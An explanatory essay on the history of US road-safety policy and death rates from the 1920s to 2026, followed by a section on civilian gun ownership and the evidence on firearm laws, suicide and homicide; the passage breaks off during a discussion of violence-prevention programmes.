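Motoring groups also helped with measures that protected everyone. In the 1920s the Commerce Department brought them together with engineers and officials in the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, whose committees worked on model city ordinances, the causes of accidents, and signs, signals and markings. Signs needed to be uniform because drivers crossed city and state lines. Insurers and state motor vehicle officials were also among the participants in the conference's fourth meeting (1934).

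Driver licences spread slowly because each state decided for itself whether to require them. Massachusetts and Missouri did from 1903, but South Dakota did not until 1954. Many early licensing laws required no test. As a senator, Harry Truman tried and failed to pass federal licensing legislation. In 1946, as president, he told a safety conference that Congress was not ready to interfere with the states.

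Cities began to install electric signals in the 1910s, and these took over much of the work of policemen at junctions. The signals prevented collisions by keeping cars and pedestrians out of the same space at the same time, but only if people obeyed them. In Chicago, pedestrians defied signals whose timing did not suit them. Liability insurance helped after a crash by compensating people injured by a driver, even if the driver had no savings. Massachusetts made it compulsory from 1927, and no other state did so until New York in 1956.

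By the 1950s safety experts compared road safety to a stool with three legs: the road, the car and the driver. Weingroff's *A Moment in Time* notes that highway agencies were always trying to improve the road, while the federal government could not require safer cars. Much of the remaining effort went into the people using the road. According to UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, Norton called the approach that prevailed from the 1920s to the 1960s "Control". In earlier work, he listed its main tools as pedestrian control, safety lessons in schools, penalties for reckless drivers and "foolproof highways".

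### More deaths at a lower rate

Between 1921 and 1965, deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell by 78%, while the number of people killed each year rose from 13,253 to 47,089. These are selected years from the FHWA table:

| Year | Vehicle miles (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 2.6 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1921 | 55.0 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1930 | 206.3 | 31,204 | 15.12 |
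| 1937 | 270.1 | 37,819 | 14.00 |
| 1945 | 250.2 | 26,785 | 10.71 |
| 1956 | 627.8 | 37,965 | 6.05 |
| 1961 | 737.4 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1965 | 887.8 | 47,089 | 5.30 |

Americans drove 16.1 times as many miles in 1965 as in 1921, but deaths per mile fell to 22 percent of the 1921 rate, so annual deaths rose to about 3.5 times their 1921 level. At the 1921 rate, about 214,000 people would have died in 1965, although Americans would surely not have driven so much on roads that dangerous.

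Driving became much safer per mile between 1921 and 1965, but the average American's risk of dying in traffic roughly doubled. About 12 in every 100,000 Americans died on the roads in 1921 and about 24 in 1965. The rate peaked at 30.8 in 1937, by the National Safety Council's count.

The earliest rates are also uncertain. The Council dates the first estimate of national mileage to 1923, so the figure for 1921 must be a later reconstruction. For 1923, the Council gives a rate of 18.65 and the federal table gives 21.02. Starting from either figure, the rate fell by more than 70% by 1965.

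*Motor-Vehicle Safety*, by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), presents the long decline in the death rate per mile since 1925 as a public health achievement and dates systematic safety efforts to the 1960s. Richter, Barach and colleagues object in *Death and injury from motor vehicle crashes* that most of the drop came before 1966. That is true in absolute terms, but the federal rate fell by a factor of 3.2 between 1925 and 1965 and by the same factor again over the next 32 years. Still, most of the decline up to 1965 came before the efforts that CDC credits had begun.

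### What brought the rate down

Drivers' growing experience does not explain the timing of the fall in the death rate well. The rate fell quickly in the 1920s, when registrations more than doubled and many drivers were beginners. It then stayed at about 15 between 1930 and 1935, even though registrations barely changed and a smaller share of drivers should have been new. Worn-out cars may have offset some improvement in driving in those years, since many owners could not afford to replace them.

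The drop in pedestrian deaths explains more of the fall in the death rate. Pedestrians made up 39% of those killed in 1937. The federal rate that year was 14.00 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, of which about 5.5 were pedestrian deaths and 8.5 were other deaths. There is no firm national share for 1921, but if pedestrians made up between half and three-quarters of deaths that year, they account for roughly two-thirds or more of the fall in the rate from 1921 to 1937.

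Pedestrian deaths per mile driven fell because the number of miles driven grew faster than the number of pedestrians killed, which does not mean walking had become safer. Cars killed 15,400 pedestrians in 1937, more than the total number of road deaths in 1921. Each person who switched from walking to driving lowered the rate, because there was one fewer pedestrian who could be hit and more miles were driven.

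People in cars must also have become safer after 1937. The death rate for everyone except pedestrians was 8.5 that year. By 1965 the rate including pedestrians was 5.30, so the rate without them must have fallen by more than 38%. PBS credits the century's decline partly to steady improvement in brakes, lights, steering and tyres, and to better highway design. The interstate highways came too late to explain much of the decline before 1965, because Congress did not fund them on a large scale until 1956, when the overall rate had already fallen to 6.05.

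Deaths also depended on where people drove. The Commerce Department (1959) reported to Congress that deaths in urban places had recently dropped by a third, mainly because fewer pedestrians died, while rural deaths had risen, mainly in crashes that involved a single vehicle. Who drove, and why, may have mattered just as much. From 1937 to 1938 deaths fell by 18% while mileage hardly changed, and a year was too short to rebuild the roads. The recession probably reduced some of the riskier driving, such as late-night trips for pleasure, but the federal table isn't detailed enough to confirm that. Nor is it detailed enough to separate the effect of better roads from that of better cars, so the share due to each remains a guess.

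### Who gave up the street

The death table leaves out what people lost when they stopped using the street. In 1920 Bessie Buckley, a Milwaukee schoolteacher, asked her newspaper whether streets were for commercial and pleasure traffic alone. By 1930 most people agreed that busy streets were for vehicles, except at crosswalks. Norton writes that the car had improved its reputation "less by killing fewer people than by enlisting others to share the responsibility".

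Children lost the most as cars took over the streets. For a time, New York police arrested boys who played in busy streets, but they stopped because the arrests shamed the children and angered their parents. Schools later shamed children who jaywalked. In Detroit in 1925, 1,300 pupils watched a twelve-year-old's trial for jaywalking, and a student jury sentenced him to wash blackboards for a week. Los Angeles voters paid for tunnels under the roads near schools, which protected children on their way to class and let the traffic above move faster.

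Adults who did not drive lost out more gradually. Cities rebuilt their roads for motorists, which made streetcars and walking worse for everyone who still depended on them. Writing in 1961, Jane Jacobs was impressed by how many people were on foot in Boston's North End, but she observed that on the typical city street, all but the most basic needs of pedestrians were steadily giving way to the car.

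## Cars under safety standards, 1966 to 2026

### From preventing crashes to surviving them

For the first half of the twentieth century, road safety mostly meant preventing crashes. Hugh De Haven helped change that. He had survived a serious crash as an Allied pilot in the First World War, and he wanted to know why other men had died in milder ones. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of up to 150 feet. How badly they were hurt depended on how they stopped as well as how fast they were falling when they landed.

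A driver moving at 30 miles an hour who stops within two inches against a rigid steering column undergoes an average deceleration of about 180 times gravity. If a seat belt and a crumpling bonnet stretch the stop to 20 inches, the average falls to about 18 times gravity. *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, a late-1960s paper by William Haddon, reports that research groups at an air force base in New Mexico, at UCLA and at Cornell confirmed that people could survive most of the impacts that were then killing them on the roads.

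Haddon, a doctor who became the first head of the federal road safety agency, thought about injuries the way epidemiologists think about infections. His paper *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* explains that energy causes crash injuries and the car only carries it, as a mosquito carries malaria. Safety measures can therefore prevent an injury at any point before a harmful amount of energy reaches the body, whoever was at fault for the crash.

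He divided the problem into three phases (before, during and after the crash) and crossed them with the people, the vehicle and the surroundings. The result, now known as the Haddon matrix, has nine cells. Suppose a man who has been drinking leaves a wet bend at night and hits a lamp post. Drink is a realistic choice, since *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, a paper from the 1970s, cites studies in which between half and three-quarters of drivers who died in crashes they had apparently caused had been drinking. These measures might have helped him:

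| Phase | People | Car | Road and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Fear of a breath test keeps him from driving | Good tyres grip the wet bend | A sign warns him of the bend |
| During the crash | He is wearing his belt | The steering column collapses and the doors stay shut | The lamp post breaks away at its base |
| After the crash | His passenger knows how to stop the bleeding | The fuel tank does not leak and catch fire | A trained ambulance crew arrives quickly |

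If the collision counts as the initial harm, everything in the lower two rows is a remedy, and Americans in the 1960s had neglected most of these remedies. Haddon cites a survey of 133 cities and towns in which 76% of the replies reported no specific training in getting injured people out of wrecks. He also argued that at least one car in five would at some time injure somebody inside it. He was answering people who still saw no point in designing cars for crashes because cars ought not to crash.

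### Nader's book and the acts of 1966

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, brought this research to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). He argued that car makers knew how to build cars that would let people survive crashes, but spent their money on styling and blamed drivers for the deaths. His first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension he blamed for drivers losing control. General Motors hired private detectives to look into his life, and in March 1966 its president apologised to him before a Senate subcommittee. The book's most famous charge held up less well than its general argument, since a federal study found in 1972 that the Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars.

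Congress passed two laws in 1966. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act let the federal government set minimum standards for every new car. The Highway Safety Act used federal money to push the states into running safety programmes that met national standards. The first car standards took effect in January 1968 and included rules for seat belts, windscreens, door locks and steering columns. Manufacturers had already begun to fit some of this equipment. Three of the four large American companies introduced energy-absorbing steering columns in the autumn of 1966, so the steering column standard mainly extended to every buyer a feature that some were already getting.

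Early claims for the equipment were far too optimistic. Haddon reported preliminary research in which the new steering columns cut drivers' injuries and deaths by 70 to 80%. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) reviews the agency's later analysis of real crashes, which found that the columns cut drivers' deaths in frontal crashes by about 12%. The two figures measure slightly different things, but that doesn't explain such a large gap.

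### The spread of the seat belt

American car makers first offered lap belts as a factory option in 1956. A lap belt holds the hips but lets the head and chest swing forward. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed a belt that crossed the chest and lap, fastened at three points and could be done up with one hand. Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent. From January 1968 new American cars had to have both lap and shoulder belts in front. These were often two separate straps until the single three-point belt became standard in the 1970s.

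Most people did not wear seat belts. For the 1974 model year, the US government required an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress outlawed the requirement before the end of 1974. The Australian state of Victoria had already made wearing a belt compulsory in December 1970, but no American state required adults to wear one until New York passed a law in 1984. That year the federal government announced that it would require air bags or automatic belts in new cars unless states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws. Car makers did not want to fit air bags, so they strongly supported these laws.

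NHTSA, the federal safety agency, has counted belt use by watching passing cars, at first in nineteen cities and from 1994 across the country:

| Year | People in front seats wearing belts |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 14% |
| 1987 | 42% |
| 1994 | 58% |
| 2000 | 71% |
| 2012 | 86% |
| 2024 | 91% |

More than thirty years therefore passed between Bohlin's design and its use by most Americans in front seats. Only part of that delay was technical. A new standard takes many years to reach every car on the road, because people keep their old ones, but by 1984 millions of Americans had belts they never used. According to Kahane, safety equipment saved 4,835 lives that year and 11,292 in 1988, and the belt laws were the main reason for the increase. The states could have had much of that benefit a decade earlier by copying Victoria. They were weighing it against the freedom of adults to take a risk that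 fell mostly, though not only, on themselves, and New Hampshire still doesn't require adults to wear belts.

### How NHTSA counted 613,501 lives

Kahane started from recorded deaths and estimated how many more people would have died if their cars had lacked the safety equipment. The estimate is based on decades of NHTSA studies, each of which compared crashes of vehicles built just before and just after a device was introduced.

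His simplified example starts with 1,000 drivers who die in frontal crashes in cars of 1960 design. Collapsible steering columns cut the risk by 12.1%, which leaves 879 deaths. Three-point belts cut the remaining risk by 42%, which leaves 510, and air bags then cut it by 25.3%, which leaves 381. The model runs this calculation backwards, so 381 recorded deaths of belted drivers in modern cars with air bags imply that the three devices saved 619 others in similar crashes. Removing the devices in a different order changes how many of the saved lives are credited to each device, but not the total.

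The method gives 613,501 lives saved by the end of 2012 when applied to every fatal crash on record since 1975 and extended back to 1960. The annual number rose from 115 in 1960 to a peak of 30,312 in 2007. Belts saved 15,485 of the 27,621 people saved in 2012, or 56%. NHTSA's official figure for belts that year is lower, at 12,174, because it counts only the additional people who would have died if nobody had buckled up but cars had kept all their other equipment. Frontal air bags ranked second, with 2,930 lives saved, though some of the earlier designs endangered children sitting in front of them.

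The estimate counts lives saved by safer cars and greater use of belts and child seats. It excludes lives saved by better roads, campaigns against drunk driving, motorcycle helmets and improvements in emergency medicine. It also excludes injuries prevented, because NHTSA did not have enough evidence to count them. It includes lives saved by devices that manufacturers fitted before any standard required them, and by some that no standard ever required, so some of the people counted would have lived without the 1966 law.

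Almost all the people saved (610,566) were inside cars and light trucks. The other 2,935 were pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists whom drivers avoided hitting because their vehicles had better brakes or electronic stability control, which helps prevent skidding.

### Peltzman's objection

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the standards had not reduced road deaths. Drivers, he reasoned, accept some danger in return for things they want, such as arriving sooner. A belt or a padded dashboard makes a crash less dangerous to the driver, who can then go faster or pay less attention without being at greater risk than before. This behavior, called *risk compensation*, is especially bad for pedestrians, who face the faster car without the new protection.

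Engineering studies at the time implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices. Peltzman estimated how deaths had varied before regulation with income, alcohol, the number of young drivers and other factors, and used those relationships to project deaths through 1972. Actual deaths were no lower than projected. In the figures over time, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased, as his theory predicted. Comparisons between states did not show the same pattern.

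Kahane's later figures suggest a simpler explanation for much of this. He estimated that safety equipment saved 2,226 lives in 1972, when 55,600 people died on the roads, so without it deaths would have been about 4% higher, not 20%. The effect was small because most cars on the road still predated the standards and few people wore belts. It would be very hard to find a 4% effect in national totals, which had risen by 8% between 1965 and 1966. Peltzman was probably right that the engineers had claimed too much, but their estimates could have been too high even if drivers took no extra risks.

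Later studies had better data. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states as their belt laws came in, and found that belt use reduced deaths overall, though by clearly less than NHTSA had assumed. They found no significant evidence that it made people drive less carefully. The longer record also goes against Peltzman's prediction about pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths fell from about 7,500 in 1975 to 4,109 in 2009, while belt use rose from very little to more than 80%. Some of that fall occurred because Americans were walking less.

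Studies in other settings have found some evidence of compensation. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) found that drivers in NASCAR stock-car races drove more recklessly as their cars became safer, though not enough to cancel the benefit. In a trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s, cabs with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as cabs without them, and their drivers braked harder. Drivers may compensate more for safety features they can feel in everyday driving, such as better brakes, than for those they notice only in a crash, such as a collapsible steering column.

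Kahane's method can't settle the question, and it would overstate the lives saved if drivers did compensate. Suppose that the three devices in his example made drivers careless enough to have 10% more crashes. About 419 people would die instead of 381. The model would scale the 419 back up to 1,100 and calculate 681 lives saved, but the true number would be 581, because only 1,000 people would have died without the devices. If compensation is as small as Cohen and Einav found, this error hardly matters, but it is a reason to treat 613,501 as less exact than it looks.

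### The death rate since 1966

According to FHWA, 50,894 people died on American roads in 1966, or 5.50 for every 100 million vehicle miles. By 2024 the rate had fallen 78%, to 1.19. It had fallen by the same percentage between 1921 and 1965, a shorter period.

Americans drove 3,294 billion miles in 2024. At the 1966 death rate, that much driving would have killed about 181,000 people, but 39,254 died. The safety standards can't be credited with the whole difference of about 142,000. As in the comparison with 1921, people would have driven less had driving stayed that dangerous. The definition of a road death has also narrowed slightly, since the figures have excluded deaths more than 30 days after a crash since 1976. Much besides the car also changed over those 58 years.

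The death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane roughly estimates that safety equipment, including the greater use of belts, cut the risk by 56%, and that everything else together cut it by 57%. These reductions multiply rather than add, so the 2012 rate was 44% of 43%, or 19%, of the 1960 rate.

Safety equipment and other factors had their largest effects at different times. Between 1966 and 1975 the overall death rate fell by 38%, but equipment reduced the risk to people in cars by only about 8%. In that decade the large postwar generation grew out of its most dangerous driving years, many interstate highways opened, and an oil crisis led to a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour. From 1983 to 2012, equipment and belt use halved the risk, while everything else combined reduced it by about a sixth. Anyone who judged the 1966 law by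 its first ten years would have credited it with a decline that mostly had other causes, and after allowing for those causes might have concluded that the law did nothing.

Progress has been poor since about 2014, when the rate reached 1.08 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, Americans drove 11% fewer miles, but 7% more of them died in crashes. The cars were the same, so the driving had changed. A common explanation is that people drove faster because the roads were emptier. Deaths rose to 43,230 in 2021, then began to fall. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died in 2025, which puts the rate still slightly above its 2014 level.

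The latest estimate, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), was published on 10 November 2026. It gives 16,750 deaths for the first half of the year, down 2.5% from the first half of 2025, and a rate of 1.02. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first quarter, and deaths fell by only 0.2% in the second. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) uses a wider definition of a road death and gives 18,460 deaths, down 2%.

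### Pedestrians, Sweden and the rest of the world

American pedestrian deaths rose by over 80% between 2009 and 2022, from 4,109 to more than 7,500, while deaths of all other road users rose by about 18%. Larger vehicles are part of the reason. Researchers at IIHS, the insurers' safety institute, reported in 2023 that vehicles with bonnets more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than low vehicles with sloping fronts. But most of the increase came after dark, which vehicle size alone does not explain. Wide, fast roads through built-up areas, poor lighting and distraction by phones probably all contribute, though nobody has established how much each one matters.

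In the 1960s Haddon estimated that the fronts of vehicles injured or killed about a third of a million Americans a year, many of them at speeds low enough for a better shape to help. He asked his readers what shape they would choose if they knew a car was going to hit them. NHTSA did not propose a standard for protecting pedestrians' heads from bonnets until 2024. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA also postponed by two years the deadline for fitting new cars with automatic emergency braking, which can stop a car before it hits someone. The agency had expected the rule to prevent 362 deaths once fully phased in. Pedestrian deaths fell by 8% in 2025, by NHTSA's estimate, but cyclists' deaths rose by 4%.

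In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted a different principle, Vision Zero, which holds that no death or serious injury on the roads is acceptable and that designers of roads and vehicles must allow for road users' mistakes. Sweden put steel-cable barriers down the middle of country roads, built roundabouts in place of crossroads, and set limits of about 20 miles an hour where cars mix with pedestrians, who usually survive being hit at that speed.

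Swedish road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to a little over 200 in 2024, or about 2 per 100,000 people, compared with more than 11 in the United States. Not all of this is due to the policy. Sweden had already cut its deaths by more than half since the 1960s, and it badly missed its first target of halving them again by 2007. Swedes also drive less than Americans. Still, the cable barriers prevented most fatal crashes on the stretches of road that had them, and they worked for drunk and careless drivers as well as good ones.

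The World Health Organization estimates that 1.19 million people died on the world's roads in 2021, only 5% fewer than in 2010. Low- and middle-income countries had 92% of the deaths and about 60% of the vehicles. More than half of the dead were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, whom belts and air bags do not protect. Many measures that worked in rich countries have not reached the places with the most deaths, and in 2023 only 35 countries had laws covering all the main car safety features.

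## Guns in civilian hands, 1920 to 2026

Civilians owned about 857 million guns in 2017, up from 650 million in 2006, according to the Small Arms Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings*. Americans owned 393 million of them, or more than one each. Karp (2018) warns in *Estimating Global Civilian-Held Firearms Numbers* that the figures are only approximate because so many owners conceal their guns. He also told reporters that American civilians were buying an average of 14 million new guns a year (Inquirer, *Report says over 1 billion small arms in world, up from 2007*, 2018). Even if all sales stopped, most of these guns would still work decades later.

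### Licensing in Britain and the United States

Britain began to license most guns while few people owned them. The Firearms Act 1920 required anyone who wanted a pistol or rifle to persuade the local chief of police that they had a good reason to own one. Ministers were worried about crime and revolution as soldiers brought weapons home from the war. Shotguns, which were common on farms, needed no licence until 1968. Parliament banned most semi-automatic rifles after a gunman killed 16 people in Hungerford in 1987, and almost all handguns after another killed 16 children and their teacher in Dunblane in 1996. By then the police had a record of every lawful handgun owner, and about 57,000 people handed in some 162,000 handguns.

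In the United States, New York required permits for handguns from 1911, but most states did not follow. In 1934 Congress considered registering handguns, dropped them from the bill after gun owners' groups objected, and taxed machine guns and sawn-off shotguns instead. Congress did not require background checks on buyers until 1994, when Americans already owned roughly 200 million guns, and the federal requirement still covers only sales by licensed dealers. Since 1986 federal law has also forbidden a national register of ordinary guns, so an American government that wanted to copy the British handgun ban would have no national list of handgun owners.

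In 2017 England and Wales had about 5 civilian guns for every 100 people and the United States about 120. Gun murders in England and Wales usually number a few dozen a year, while the American total is well over 10,000. Licensing can't explain all of that difference, because England already had few murders before 1920, when almost any adult could buy a pistol. The 1920 Act probably kept guns scarce, which made the later bans much easier to carry out.

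### Suicide, homicide and mass shootings

Guns killed 46,728 people in the United States in 2023. About 27,300 of these deaths were suicides and 17,900 were homicides. Mass shootings accounted for well under 5% of the deaths by any common definition. The research organisation RAND (2026) notes that counts and trends in mass shootings are inconsistent across definitions.

Gun deaths happen in different ways, so a measure that prevents one kind may do little about another. Many suicide attempts follow a short crisis. Most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, but few survive an attempt with a gun. A locked cabinet or a week's delay can therefore save a life even if it does nothing to relieve the distress. A man who shoots a rival in a street dispute may have bought his gun illegally, avoiding any waiting period. Mass killers often plan for weeks and buy their guns lawfully,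 so a waiting period may not stop them, but the type of gun they can buy affects how many people they kill.

According to RAND, household gun ownership is associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates between US states, more than any other factor it examined. But states with many guns also tend to be rural and thinly populated, which could itself raise suicide rates. Alaska and Colorado have considerably higher suicide rates than other states with similar gun ownership.

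In a study published in 2020, David Studdert and colleagues followed 26 million adults in California for up to twelve years. Men who owned handguns died by suicide at more than three times the rate of men who did not, and women who owned them at about seven times the rate of other women. Owners were no more likely than other people to die by suicide using other methods. If the difference arose only because people already at risk of suicide bought guns more often, owners should have had higher rates of suicide by other methods too, unless nearly all of those at risk chose the gun.

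### Soldiers' rifles in Switzerland and Israel

A Swiss army reform let researchers test what happens when people lose easy access to a gun. Swiss conscripts traditionally kept their army weapons at home. In 2003 Switzerland cut its army by about half, lowered the usual age of discharge from 43 to 33 and made it harder for departing soldiers to keep their guns. Thomas Reisch and colleagues (2013) compared suicides among men aged 18 to 43 before and after the reform, using women and older men as comparison groups. Gun suicides fell among the younger men, and neither comparison group showed a similar fall. The researchers estimated that suicides by other methods offset 22% of the reduction.

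Israeli soldiers, most of them aged 18 to 21, used to take their rifles home at weekends. In 2006 the army told them to leave the rifles on base. Gad Lubin and colleagues (2010) found that suicides fell by 40%, from an average of 28 a year in 2003–2005 to 16.5 in 2007–2008. Most of the fall was in gun suicides at weekends, and the number on weekdays did not change significantly.

The numbers are small, and the Israeli army was expanding its other suicide prevention work around the same time. But better counselling should have helped on weekdays as well as weekends, so the weekend pattern is good evidence that the rifles mattered. The measure also cost almost nothing and left the army with as many rifles as before. However, armies own their weapons and can order soldiers to leave them behind, while governments don't have that relationship with people who bought their own guns.

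### The dispute over Australia's buyback

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Some states had already tightened their laws after earlier shootings in Melbourne and Sydney, according to *Mass shootings and firearm control* (2020), a draft paper published by the Australian Institute of Criminology. Within two weeks of Port Arthur, every state and territory agreed to common rules. The National Firearms Agreement banned semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, required a licence and a stated reason for owning any gun, and imposed a 28-day wait before a purchase. The government used a one-off income tax levy to buy back about 640,000 guns, perhaps a fifth of those in the country.

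Gun deaths continued to fall afterwards, as they had since at least 1979. Researchers disagree about how much the agreement sped up the decline. In 2006, *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms* reported that gun homicides and gun suicides had both begun to fall at least twice as fast. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, summarised in Macquarie University's *Australia 20 years after gun reform*, put the average fall in total gun deaths at 3% a year before the reform and 5% after it. Over twenty years, a 3% annual fall leaves 54% of the original rate and a 5% fall leaves 36%, so the difference is large if the reform caused it. The change in pace was statistically significant for gun suicides but not for gun homicides.

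Baker and McPhedran, in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, used the pattern of deaths before 1996 to predict deaths in the years that followed. Only gun suicides were lower than predicted, and they thought social changes might also explain that. Lee and Suardi (2008), in *Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, looked for sudden breaks in the figures and found little evidence of any effect on gun homicide or suicide. Their method detects abrupt changes better than gradual ones, and a year-long buyback followed by slower changes in who could get a licence might not produce a clear break.

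*The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018) compared gun deaths with deaths by other means, because the law should affect only gun deaths. It found no extra improvement in gun suicides among women, and among men the trend was worse than the comparison predicted. Suicides by other means had started to fall by more than 4% a year, so something besides the gun law was reducing suicide. A study of gun deaths alone could mistake that decline for the effect of the gun buyback.

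Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill (2010) compared Australian states to try to separate the buyback's effect from national influences such as a stronger economy, which can't easily explain differences between states. Gun suicides fell further where people had handed in more guns per head, and Leigh and Neill estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80%. But Australia has only eight states and territories, and Tasmania, where people handed in the most guns per head, has a small population, so its annual figures vary widely.

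The result for mass shootings is more striking. Australia had 13 shootings with at least five victims killed in the 18 years up to Port Arthur and none in the next 22, until a farmer shot six members of his family in 2018. A statistical model published that year put the odds of such a gap at about one in 200,000 if the earlier rate had continued. That figure probably overstates how unlikely the gap was, because the model assumes that mass shootings happen independently, and killers sometimes imitate each other. New Zealand kept semi-automatic rifles legal and also had no comparable shooting from 1997 until 2019, when a gunman using such rifles killed 51 people in Christchurch.

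Ramchand and Saunders conclude in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia* that the strongest evidence is consistent with fewer gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, though they note that such deaths were already declining. Their conclusion seems fair. The case for a large effect on homicide overall is weak, partly because Australia had few gun homicides to prevent.

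### How well American laws have worked

Since the United States has 50 states with different laws, it ought to be a good place to measure their effects. RAND reviews the studies and grades the evidence for each effect. "Limited" evidence can rest on a single sound study, "moderate" requires at least two that agree, and "supportive" requires at least three, using more than one set of data. The fifth edition, published in January 2026, covers 207 studies. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, summarises its grades, including these:

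| Law | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Child-access prevention | Fewer gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among young people | Supportive |
| Higher minimum age for buying a gun | Fewer gun suicides among young people | Supportive |
| Waiting periods | Fewer gun suicides and total homicides | Moderate |
| Background checks by dealers | Fewer gun homicides | Moderate |
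| Permit to purchase | Fewer gun homicides and total homicides | Limited |
| "Red flag" orders to remove guns from people in crisis | Fewer gun suicides and total suicides | Limited |
| Carry permits for anyone who meets basic criteria | More homicides and violent crime | Supportive |
| "Stand your ground" self-defence laws | More homicides | Supportive |

These grades describe confidence in an effect, not its size. Permit-to-purchase laws, which require buyers to get a licence before going to the shop, illustrate the difference. Alexander McCourt and colleagues (2020) compared states that changed these laws with weighted mixes of other states with similar earlier trends. They estimated that gun homicides fell by 28% after Connecticut adopted such a law in 1995 and rose by 47% after Missouri repealed one in 2007. Those are very large effects, but few states have adopted or repealed such laws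 in recent decades, and something else may have contributed to the rise in Missouri. The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, reported that RAND's fourth edition also found limited evidence that licensing may reduce mass shootings.

Opposition to permits is mostly about principle. TheGunMag, published by a gun-rights group, reports a study by Michael Siegel in which permit laws were followed by falls in gun homicide of between 2% and 32%, but objects that a permit turns a constitutional right into a privilege granted by the government. Evidence about deaths can't settle that objection, but it can show the reduction in deaths a state may forgo by accepting it.

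Child-access laws punish adults who leave guns where children can get them. They have the best grade in the review, but nobody is certain how they work. *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US* (Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues, 2026) begins by noting that it is unclear whether the laws change how people store guns. A gun safe protects people only if its owner uses it, and police can't see into homes to check, as they can see into passing cars to check seat belts. Even so, RAND's *Firearm Use and Storage Restrictions Associated with Reduction in Firearm Deaths* (2020) estimates that a state combining a child-access law with restrictive rules on carrying guns and on self-defence would have 11% fewer gun deaths than a state with the opposite rules.

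The Second Amendment Foundation's *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report* dismisses RAND's review because Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy the foundation calls left-wing, pays for it. RAND discloses the funding. Bias in the choice of studies is a reasonable worry, but a review written to promote gun control would probably not have found so much of the evidence inconclusive, including most of the evidence on mass shootings. A more serious weakness is that 50 states provide too few cases to separate the effects of laws that are often in force together, especially their effects on rare events, as RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* admits.

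### Saving people who have been shot

Anthony Harris and colleagues argued in *Murder and Medicine* (2002) that trauma care, the main remedy for gunshot wounds, had hidden a large rise in American violence. Murders made up 5.6% of the murders and serious assaults recorded by police in 1960, but only 1.7% in 1999. The share fell fastest in the 1970s, when cities were setting up modern ambulance services, and was lower in counties with better hospital care. They estimated that without medical progress since 1960, the country would have had 45,000 to 70,000 murders a year in the late 1990s, instead of the actual 15,000 to 20,000.

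Critics replied that recorded assaults had grown partly because police were recording more of them. By 1999, victims could call 911, and officers wrote up domestic attacks they would once have ignored. Recorded serious assaults rose from about 154,000 in 1960 to 916,000 in 1999. If the true number in 1960 was twice the recorded one, the share of assaults that killed fell by about 42%, not 70%. Douglas Eckberg (2015) used surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime, which do not depend on police records, and did not find the same fall. Philip Cook and colleagues (2017) found that the share of gunshot assaults that killed was roughly constant between 2003 and 2012. Surgeons were surely not getting worse in those years, but victims may have arrived with more wounds.

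Medicine has almost certainly saved many people from dying of gunshots since 1960, but the estimate of 45,000 or more murders is too uncertain to show how many. Studies of access to care are more reliable. In Chicago, Marie Crandall and colleagues (2013) found that people shot more than five miles from a trauma centre were more likely to die. In 2018 the University of Chicago opened an adult trauma centre on the South Side, which had lacked one for decades. Philadelphia's police often drive gunshot victims to hospital in patrol cars instead of waiting for an ambulance. Roger Band and colleagues (2014) found that, after adjusting for injury severity, these victims were somewhat more likely to survive than those taken by ambulance.

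Trauma care prevents few deaths from gun suicide, since most people who shoot themselves die before anyone can treat them. It also does little for survivors who can't walk. But it has a practical advantage, since it doesn't require agreement about who should own a gun.

### Policing and work with likely shooters

A small number of young men, many of them in gangs or looser groups, commit a large share of the shootings in American cities. In the mid-1990s Boston's police, prosecutors and social workers called gang members to meetings and told them that if any member killed someone, the whole gang would face the consequences. They also offered help to anyone who wanted to leave. Anthony Braga and colleagues (2001) credited this programme, Operation Ceasefire, with a 63% fall in the monthly number of youth homicides. Violence was also falling in many other cities, though in most of them less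 steeply than in Boston. In 2018 Braga and others reviewed 24 evaluations of similar schemes. Most found less crime, but none was a randomised trial and the better-designed ones found smaller effects.

A Chicago programme called READI offered men at very high risk 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy. Monica Bhatt and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 2,456 men to receive the offer or not. The offer did not significantly reduce their combined measure of serious violence. Arrests for shootings and murders fell by 65%, but the researchers could not rule out chance after adjusting for the number of outcomes they tested.

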